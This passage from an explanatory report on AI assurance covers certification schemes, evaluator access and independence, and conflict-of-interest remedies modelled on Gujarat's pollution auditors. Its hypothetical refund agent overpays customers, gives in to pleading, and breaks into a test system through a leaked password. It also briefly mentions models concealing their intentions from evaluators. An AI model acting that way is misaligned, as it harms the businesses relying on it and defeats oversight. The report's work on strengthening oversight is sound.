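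In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering to fill this gap. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. Schellman advertises it as a single examination of cyber and AI risk. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the offering is in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

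The pairing could improve record-keeping. Under the AICPA's attestation standards, accountants have 60 days after issuing a report to close the file, and then may not delete anything from it until the retention period ends. The benefit for agent testing depends on whether AIUC's run logs go into the accountant's file. If only a summary of AIUC's results does, the rule would not cover the underlying logs. Buyers in the pilot should also ask whether the accountant's opinion covers the technical tests or only the company's controls.

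The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until mid-January 2027. The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### Certifying the organisation instead

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has a policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, reviews its own performance and corrects mistakes. Under one control, the organisation keeps event logs at least while a system is in use, and decides which other stages of the system's life to log. The organisation also writes a statement of which controls it applies and why it has left others out, and buyers can ask to see this statement.

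An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to test an agent. The refund shop's software supplier could manage AI carefully and hold a valid certificate while its agent overpaid customers. An agent could also do well in AIUC's tests even if nobody at the company watched for model updates. The two certificates assess different things, and Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certifiers' skills, independence, confidentiality and process, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. Few individuals have the mix of technical, legal, ethical and industry knowledge needed to audit AI, so a certifier may have to assemble a team.

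The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, STAR for AI, is mainly a public registry. It builds on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance controls, and also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Some entries are companies' own assessments and others depend on an outside auditor, so buyers have to check which kind they are reading. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to confirm that a company has built audit procedures into its development process, such as logs of model versions. These logs are useful for tracing changes to an agent, but the auditor is checking the developer's records, not the evaluator's.

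### What does "accredited" mean?

The value of accreditation depends on who grants it. In the ISO system, national bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States accredit certifiers under ISO/IEC 17011. They review a certifier's procedures and staff, and watch its auditors work at a client's premises. Accreditation covers a stated scope, runs in cycles of up to five years with checks during each cycle, and can end early if the certifier's work is poor. An accreditation body may not sell the certification services it accredits.

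Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and those that certify AI management systems also follow ISO/IEC 42006. They audit a new client in two stages, return at least once a year, and repeat the full audit every three years. The people who carried out the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate must identify the edition of the standard that the auditors used; AIUC-1 does not require this. The certifier keeps its records for the current three-year cycle and one more.

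ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services, and is the closest fit for a certificate about an agent. The certifier evaluates the product, and someone who took no part in the evaluation reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 17065 allows the certifier to own the scheme, so AIUC could write a standard and certify against it, but an outside body would examine whether AIUC's other business interests threatened its impartiality.

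AIUC approves its own auditors. Zeltser concludes that AIUC calls AIUC-1 a standard on its own authority, without the backing of an external accreditation body. Under ISO/IEC 17011, AIUC could not act as the accreditation body for this scheme, because it also runs the tests and issues the certificates. Its approval resembles a licence, and Schellman's announcement uses "accredited" in the headline but "authorized" in the text. Such licences are common, and a scheme's owner has good reason to exclude incompetent auditors. The payment-card industry, for example, licenses its own security assessors, including Schellman.

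The two meanings are easy to confuse. On 17 November 2025, BSI became the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI (2025). Its AIUC-1 page lists its three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations as a reason to choose BSI. These are evidence that BSI can audit how an organisation manages AI, but a hurried buyer might think UKAS had also checked its AIUC-1 work.

### The standard's owner also sells insurance

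AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies whose agents qualify. Zeltser considers this the design's most serious weakness and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, so it has an incentive to please them, as credit-rating agencies did with the borrowers who paid them.

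The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This argument has some force, since an ordinary certifier may lose only its reputation when a product fails, while an insurer also loses money.

How much AIUC would lose depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business. Suppose an agent's owner pays a £20,000 premium, AIUC receives 15%, and the agent causes an insured loss of £500,000. The partner would pay the claim and AIUC would keep its £3,000, although it might lose the partnership if such claims became common. The threat of losing the partnership does put pressure on AIUC, but more slowly and weakly than the founders' reply suggests. AIUC also faces no insurance loss when a certified company buys no policy, or when a harm never leads to a claim, for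 example when an agent wrongly refuses thousands of small refunds.

Zeltser also criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which leaves the company seeking certification to decide what to submit. AIUC has since proposed definitions to the Financial Stability Board, including one for an "agentic system" that covers the tools, permissions, memory and human oversight around the model, but the July release of its own standard has no definition. Zeltser further objects that the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in SOC 2, and warns that promises of "fast and easy" reports have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

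In its response to the Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and argued that banks should be free to use other frameworks if the assessor's independence, conflicts and methods are transparent. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods could cause "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 is exposed to this risk because one company tests every agent in the scheme, so a mistake in that company's scenarios or grading could affect every certificate. The simplest improvement would be to let a second, unconnected laboratory repeat a sample of the tests, which would require AIUC to keep run logs clear enough for outsiders to follow.

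### How the schemes compare

The table scores each scheme on the evaluator's or auditor's records, not the logs a company keeps of its agent in use. The AIUC-1 row covers the July 2026 requirements. The table omits the joint offering with the AICPA because it is still being piloted.

| Scheme | Run records | Versioning | Method disclosure | Tamper evidence | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
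| AIUC-1 | Partial: scope, results and repairs, but no complete run logs | Partial: public changelog; release named on the certificate not stated | Partial: public requirements; pass marks not stated | Not stated | Partial: a mark in the STAR registry; publication of scores not stated |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None: no agent test required | Partial: edition of the standard on the certificate; agent version not stated | Partial: certifiers publish their audit process | Not stated | Partial: certificate status on request, without the audit report |
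| STAR for AI | Not stated | Partial: auditors look for logs of model versions | Partial: public controls and audit guidelines | Not stated | Partial: public registry entries; agent test scores not stated |
| SOC 2 | Partial: accountant's working papers, but no agent test required | Partial: system description and dates; agent version not stated | Good for recipients of a Type 2 report | Partial: no deletions after the file closes, but no outside witness | None: private report |

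## What access and freedom does an evaluator need?

A report on an AI agent can list every score but omit how much of the agent the evaluator could examine. Suppose two evaluators each report that the refund agent made no improper payments. The first spent two days sending complaints through the shop's public chat window, while the second spent four weeks with the scaffold code, the tool logs and a copy of the model without its provider's safety filters. If those filters blocked the first evaluator's malicious messages, that evaluator's result is poor evidence of how the agent would handle one that got through.

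A reader can tell the two findings apart only if each evaluator states what it could see, for how long, and what it had to take on trust. The evaluator should also state who controlled publication, because access is of little benefit to the public if the developer decides which results are published.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence each audit supports. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and management, because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally.

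| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit supports | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | To a large extent, information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
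| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | More confidence, without ruling out serious deception | Nobody yet, except in pilots |
| AAL-4 | Full internal access over several years | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Nobody yet, except in later pilots |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the proposal calls for leading developers to seek AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. An AAL-2 audit would reveal problems such as negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between a company's policies and its behaviour. The length and depth of access given for AAL-4 also come from this summary.

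The levels differ most in how far they protect readers from a dishonest company. At AAL-1, a company might show the auditor one version of a model and release another, or hide a bad internal result, without the auditor noticing. With deeper access, the auditor can check the company's statements against governance records, computing use and staff interviews. Auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at AAL-4. Nobody has tested that claim, because Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Every current audit therefore depends partly on the company's honesty, and the auditor should list the statements it could not check. Secure hardware can shorten that list by proving which model ran.

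Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Under that rule, the May finding on the refund agent would have lapsed with the provider's September update, before anyone retested the agent.

The proposal comes from AVERI, a non-profit whose co-founder Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, is among AVERI's funders, and two of the paper's authors list AIUC as their employer. The paper recommends that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers, which could bring AIUC business. Other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems as outside evaluators and could also gain work from the proposal.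 These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's call for more audits, but they have less bearing on the scale itself, which favours no particular auditor or insurer.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the access an evaluator receives on a scale from AL1 to AL3. These labels are easily confused with those for assurance levels, which describe how far readers can trust a conclusion. They wrote the paper because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

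The scale combines access to the model with information about it. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model queries and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internal calculations and can fine-tune the model (train it further).

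| Level | Model access | Information | Matching term in the EU Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

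Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code's "best practice" as the lowest level of access. Under that interpretation, a developer could truthfully advertise best-practice access after giving evaluators little more than an ordinary customer gets. An evaluator would do better to describe its access in plain terms.

Access also includes time. Evaluators have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the institute's most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks.

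The scale was designed for models and is harder to apply to agents, because two companies may control access. The shop can hand over the refund agent's scaffold, permissions and tool logs, but only the model's provider can reveal the model's internal calculations or switch off its filters. An evaluator could have complete access to the shop's part of the agent and only black-box access to the model, so it should report the level of access to each separately.

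### How access changes the result

An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) when filters on the released model hide it or when query limits leave too few results to draw a conclusion. Access to a version without refusals or filters addresses the first problem. The model's written reasoning can show whether it failed a task or declined to try.

Token probabilities help an evaluator measure rare behaviour. Suppose the refund agent has to answer "pay" or "refuse" to a fraudulent claim, and the model gives "pay" a probability of 1 in 5,000. An evaluator with black-box access who sends the claim 500 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no payment ((1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰). With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability from a single query. At 10,000 such claims a month, the shop could expect about two improper payments. The method works less well over a long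 task, where an agent can reach the same bad outcome by many routes.

A false positive occurs when the evaluator overestimates a dangerous ability. For example, an agent might break into a test system on the evaluator's last day because someone had left the password in a file. An evaluator with another week could remove the file and rerun the test. An evaluator with information about the training data could also discover that a model had memorised the test answers.

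Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the same access creates risks for developers. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and an honest evaluator who works for several developers might carry technical knowledge between them. The paper points to safeguards that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of which files each person opened. Setting these up takes staff time, and the developer may have few people who know how.

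### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the relationship between an evaluator and the company whose system it tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

AEF-1 requires enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the amount depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator checking whether the refund agent respects its payment limit mainly needs the agent's permissions and tool logs. An evaluator checking whether the model conceals its intentions may need its reasoning or internal calculations.

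Independence requires that the company has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's ownership stake. The standard also covers the evaluator's freedom to analyse the evidence, the transparency of its methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it complies. Before a model's release, SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. In its public report, it lists which versions it had and when. If the access was too limited for a proper assessment, it says so in the report and describes the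 likely effect on its judgement of the risk.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses whether it was paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. If it later finds a mistake, it publishes a correction.

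These are SecureBio's own commitments, and an outsider would need its contracts and drafts to verify them. Disputes could also arise because a filter's failure against a particular attack could be both a trade secret and an unfavourable result. SecureBio's published practices do not provide for an outside arbiter.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation team works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not whether they left such a job last month or have an offer to start one next month. In contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

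Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR apparently disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosure section of its report. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may catch some cases that its specific questions miss. But that duty depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and a direct question about recent and prospective jobs would be easy to add.

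AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the case shows why readers need to know about an evaluator's ties across the industry, including to companies that might benefit from a bad result.

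### The developers' conditions

Leading AI developers want access to fit the purpose of each assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An assessor who repeats the developer's tests may need the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. One who applies new methods usually needs more time with the model, and perhaps a version with limited safety training.

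In either case, the Forum's report recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and protecting training data and model weights. Assessors should show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, follow strict rules on data, and keep to confidentiality agreements. These conditions are reasonable because an assessor may have a more dangerous version of a model than the public ever will. A Google-supported report by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, takes a similar approach, with a matrix that sets types of access against security risks.

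"Minimum necessary" is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what an evaluator will need. If the refund agent stops just before an improper payment, the evaluator may need to see its reasoning to find out whether it recognised the fraud or crashed. A contract could include a quick procedure for requesting more access, and the evaluator could report any requests the developer refuses.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors who only read documents can miss differences between the design a company intended and the system it runs. They also cannot find new attacks as well as assessors who test the system directly.

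### Keeping the test from the developer

Evaluators need privacy too, because running a test on the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer. They could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers almost never share the weights for that purpose. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark private.

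SecureBio uses simpler precautions. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It gives developers overall results but not solutions, so they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. Its tests contain canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help people detect a leak.

This secrecy conflicts with fairness to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but a developer that sees only its total score cannot find errors in the answer key. An outside expert with access to the secret tasks could settle such disputes.

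### Who controls publication?

The frameworks differ most on who decides what the public may read. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors to report their methods and results thoroughly, but its report mentions no right to publish them and leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and allowing the auditor and the company to publish a summary or redacted version.

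The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes furthest. It calls for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices to have full editorial control and be able to release both their findings and the evidence. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.

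OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense when the finding is a working attack that other people could copy. It is harder to justify for a poor score, because customers keep relying on the agent in the meantime. If the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, it would handle about 30,000 during a three-month delay. Allowing the evaluator to publish after a fixed deadline, even if the developer hasn't finished its repairs, would limit this harm.

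The first agreements under these principles were narrower than many evaluators had hoped. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

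In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. Both judgements seem fair. Four months inside a developer is far more than the few days outside evaluators have often had, but still less than an employee gets.

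Apollo Research secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. These rights are weaker than a right to publish every finding, but they at least let an evaluator that cannot reveal a result warn readers that its access or its report was incomplete.

Formal rights may not be enough if an evaluator needs the developer's invitation for its next project. The Forum's letter therefore asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests written access terms that last several years, and judges independence by whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. It applies this standard to Kenya's part in an international exercise on AI agents. Kenya's evaluators were credited as co-authors, but the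 public record doesn't show that they had a right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools.

### What the evaluator has to document

| Framework | Access it calls for | Control of publication | What the evaluator documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Deep, secure access in proportion to the audit's scope and level | Full report for the company; summary or redacted version for the public | Scope, assurance level, reasoning, conclusions, and the conditions under which they hold |
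| Charnock and colleagues | AL1, AL2 or AL3, depending on the model | Not part of the scale | Model access, information and time |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Enough to assess the claim | The evaluator, after the developer identifies confidential information | Versions, settings, dates, funding, conflicts and the effect of redactions |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | The evaluator, after time-limited redaction | Methods, findings, access and terms of the work |
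| Frontier Model Forum | The minimum necessary for the purpose | No right to publish mentioned | Methods, results, limitations and their meaning for safety |

An evaluator can meet most of these documentation requirements with one short statement, even if the developer granted little access. For the fictional refund agent's May test, the statement might read as follows. The evaluator had the shop's scaffold code, permissions and complete tool logs from 2 to 12 May. It used the model through the provider's ordinary service, with safeguards on, and could not see the model's internal calculations. It asked for a version without safeguards, and the provider refused. It relied on the provider's statement that the model was the 2 March version. The shop paid a fixed fee and reviewed the draft for five days. The only redaction it requested, the address of an internal server, does not affect the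 conclusion.

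## Who checks the evaluator and answers for its errors?

The shop that paid for the May test of the refund agent also chose the evaluator and can hire a different one next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on reducing this conflict of interest comes from pollution auditors in India, because researchers there changed the auditors' incentives at random and then checked their readings.

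### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, many highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have needed an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and it could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

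Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but independent engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

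The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and a small profit.
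- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To rank the auditors, the team calculated a score for each pollutant:

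D = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. If an auditor reported 120 units, the back-check found 180 and the standard deviation was 100, D would be −0.6. The team averaged D separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the score penalises an auditor who consistently reports too little pollution more than one whose readings are merely imprecise.

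### What the new incentives achieved

Under the old system, the auditors' readings met the legal limits 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did, compared with about 5 points under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the new system.

Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

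The factories under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system affect it. When the team capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

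The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonus separately. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Higher pay without checks, for example, would let auditors keep the money and go on inventing readings. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

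### Would this work for AI evaluators?

The incentives in Gujarat and in AI evaluation are similar enough to take the result seriously, and few outsiders can tell a careful AI test from a careless one. The Gujarat case also shows that licences, rotation and the threat of disqualification may achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret for AI agents. Suppose an evaluator reports that the refund agent passed 184 of 200 scenarios (92%), and a back-checker finds that it passed 52 of 60 new ones (87%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 15 points, so chance could easily explain it. If 20 such back-checks of one evaluator showed the same average gap, the interval would be about 3 to 7 points, and the overseer would have good reason to suspect bias. The overseer should therefore judge evaluators mainly on patterns across many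 tests, as the Gujarat scheme did. Back-checkers also need the same agent configuration, which may no longer exist if they wait too long.

Back-checking one test in five would catch many deliberate falsifications. If an evaluator falsified three tests in a year, the chance that at least one faced a back-check would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With six falsified tests over two years, the chance would be about 74%. If each back-check cost as much as the original test, the total cost of testing would rise by 20%.

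An overseer could also look for scores that cluster just above the pass mark, which may mean that the evaluator inflated them. But a company may also have improved its agent until it barely passed and then stopped. Back-checks can show which happened. In Gujarat, factories might have been aiming just below the limit, but the engineers who did the back-checks found that they were not.

The effect on emissions is the least certain to carry over. Gujarat's regulator could close factories, and the factories with the most to fear from it improved. The refund shop may face no comparable penalty, although its insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover.

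Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all doing standard measurements. But few groups can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and each needs time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would also make sense for frontier models, while short ones might suit simple commercial agents.

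### Who could choose and pay instead?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million at the spending levels the paper cites. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. It would rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

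This would copy two of the Gujarat changes, outside selection and central payment. The proposal has no random back-checks, and adding them would make it stronger. The companies could also threaten to stop contributing after a bad report, unless a law or a long contract required them to continue. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should provide the initial funding, which makes the non-profit's independence especially important.

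The fund is for general-purpose models, so it would not help the refund shop. A certification scheme could do something similar for commercial agents by collecting a standard fee from each applicant and assigning one of its approved testers. This would require no new law, but companies that disliked it could choose a more lenient scheme, so buyers and insurers would have to insist on assigned testers.

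### Keeping evaluators away from their own work

An evaluator may also be reluctant to criticise something it helped build. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs Schellman, the accounting firm that audits companies for AIUC-1 certificates, and was responding to the September 2026 White House accord, in which leading developers promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

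Desai calls for minimum qualifications, open methods and independent quality reviews. Assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, including commercial relationships, before they start, and their reports should explain what they left out. Schellman sells this kind of service, and demanding qualifications would favour established firms over small research groups. The argument about the accord's missing definitions is sound regardless of who makes it. But Desai's list would still let the developer choose and pay its assessor, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat.

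Desai stops short of proposing a ban on firms judging their own designs. American accounting law has such a ban, which forbids a public company's auditors from designing its financial information systems. A similar ban for AI would need careful drafting because evaluators often help developers by explaining failures. An evaluator could tell the shop that its agent gave in to 9 of 40 customers who pleaded for an exception, and supply the logs. If the evaluator then rewrote the agent's prompt for a fee, a different evaluator should retest the agent.

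### Peer review and public inspection

Most of these remedies change the evaluator's incentives, but someone still has to examine its work. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, a speaker from OpenAI told a workshop in 2024 that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas.

Peer review is one way to check evaluators. American accounting firms that carry out audits or similar work typically have another firm review their quality controls and a sample of their files every three years. Reviewers understand the work, and the arrangement needs few government staff. However, the firm under review generally chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the firm it checks. AI evaluation is also a small field, so groups that review each other might be too lenient, or too harsh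 if they compete for the same contracts. An outside body should assign the reviewers and choose the files.

Public inspection goes further. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose audits and read the work papers. Public companies and stockbrokers fund it through compulsory fees, so no auditor can switch to a more lenient inspector. The PCAOB publishes part of each inspection report, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

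An AI inspectorate could choose tests from an evaluator's append-only record, rerun a few, and compare the logs with the provider's bills. It would need legal powers, secure facilities and staff who could earn more at the companies under test. It would also need protection from political pressure, since the PCAOB's enforcement slowed sharply after its chair left in 2025.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
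|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Evaluators no longer depend on one developer's payments | Contributors could withdraw; nobody repeats the tests |
| Random assignment | Companies cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | Few evaluators can do specialised work |
| Random back-checks | False results become riskier to report | Small differences may be due to chance |
| Ban on judging one's own designs | Evaluators have no work of their own to defend | The client still chooses and pays |
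| Peer review | Experts examine methods and files | Reviewers may be friends or rivals |
| Public inspection | An outsider can demand evidence and impose penalties | It needs a law, money and independence from politicians |

The most promising approach for commercial agents probably combines evaluators assigned by the certification scheme, a standard fee and random back-checks. It comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and a scheme could start it without waiting for a public inspectorate.

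### When a finding turns out to be wrong

Even an honest and well-supervised evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the refund evaluator discovers in July that its grader wrongly passed some conversations in May. The agent had originally passed 184 of 200 conversations. To meet the standard, the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval had to exceed 85%, which required at least 180 passes. If the corrected score is 181, the agent still meets the standard and the evaluator should publish the correction, but if it is 179, the evaluator has to withdraw the finding.

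The evaluator also needs to check every other test that used the same grader. The ISO/IEC 17025 standard requires testing laboratories to assess how serious a fault is, tell the customer where necessary and recall the affected work.

If the investigation will take more than a day or two, the evaluator or certifier should suspend the finding in the meantime. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, provides for suspension, usually for no more than six months. That is too long for an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month. Two weeks might be enough to rerun 200 scenarios, and the evaluator should extend the suspension only if it publishes a reason.

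The shop should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the test or the original decision, as certifiers' rules already require. Its customers and insurer need a similar way to complain about a certificate that is still valid but should not be. The certificate should stay suspended during an appeal if relying on it could cause serious losses.

Withdrawing a certificate does little good if the people relying on it don't hear about it. PCAOB's AS 2905 covers auditors who learn, after issuing a report, of facts that would have changed it. If the client refuses to tell the people who rely on the report, the auditor generally has to notify the client, the regulator and everyone it knows is relying on the report that they should no longer do so. An AI evaluator could keep a contact list of people who rely on its certificates and give each certificate a web page showing its current status,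 which an insurer could check automatically every day.

The page should also distinguish between a finding that was wrong from the start and one that has become outdated. If the grader was faulty, a customer who relied on the certificate in June relied on a bad test. If the provider changed the model on 1 September, the certificate may have been sound in June. Marking both as "withdrawn" would hide whether the certificate was sound when the customer relied on it, which is what matters most in a later dispute.

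### Who pays for a wrong finding?

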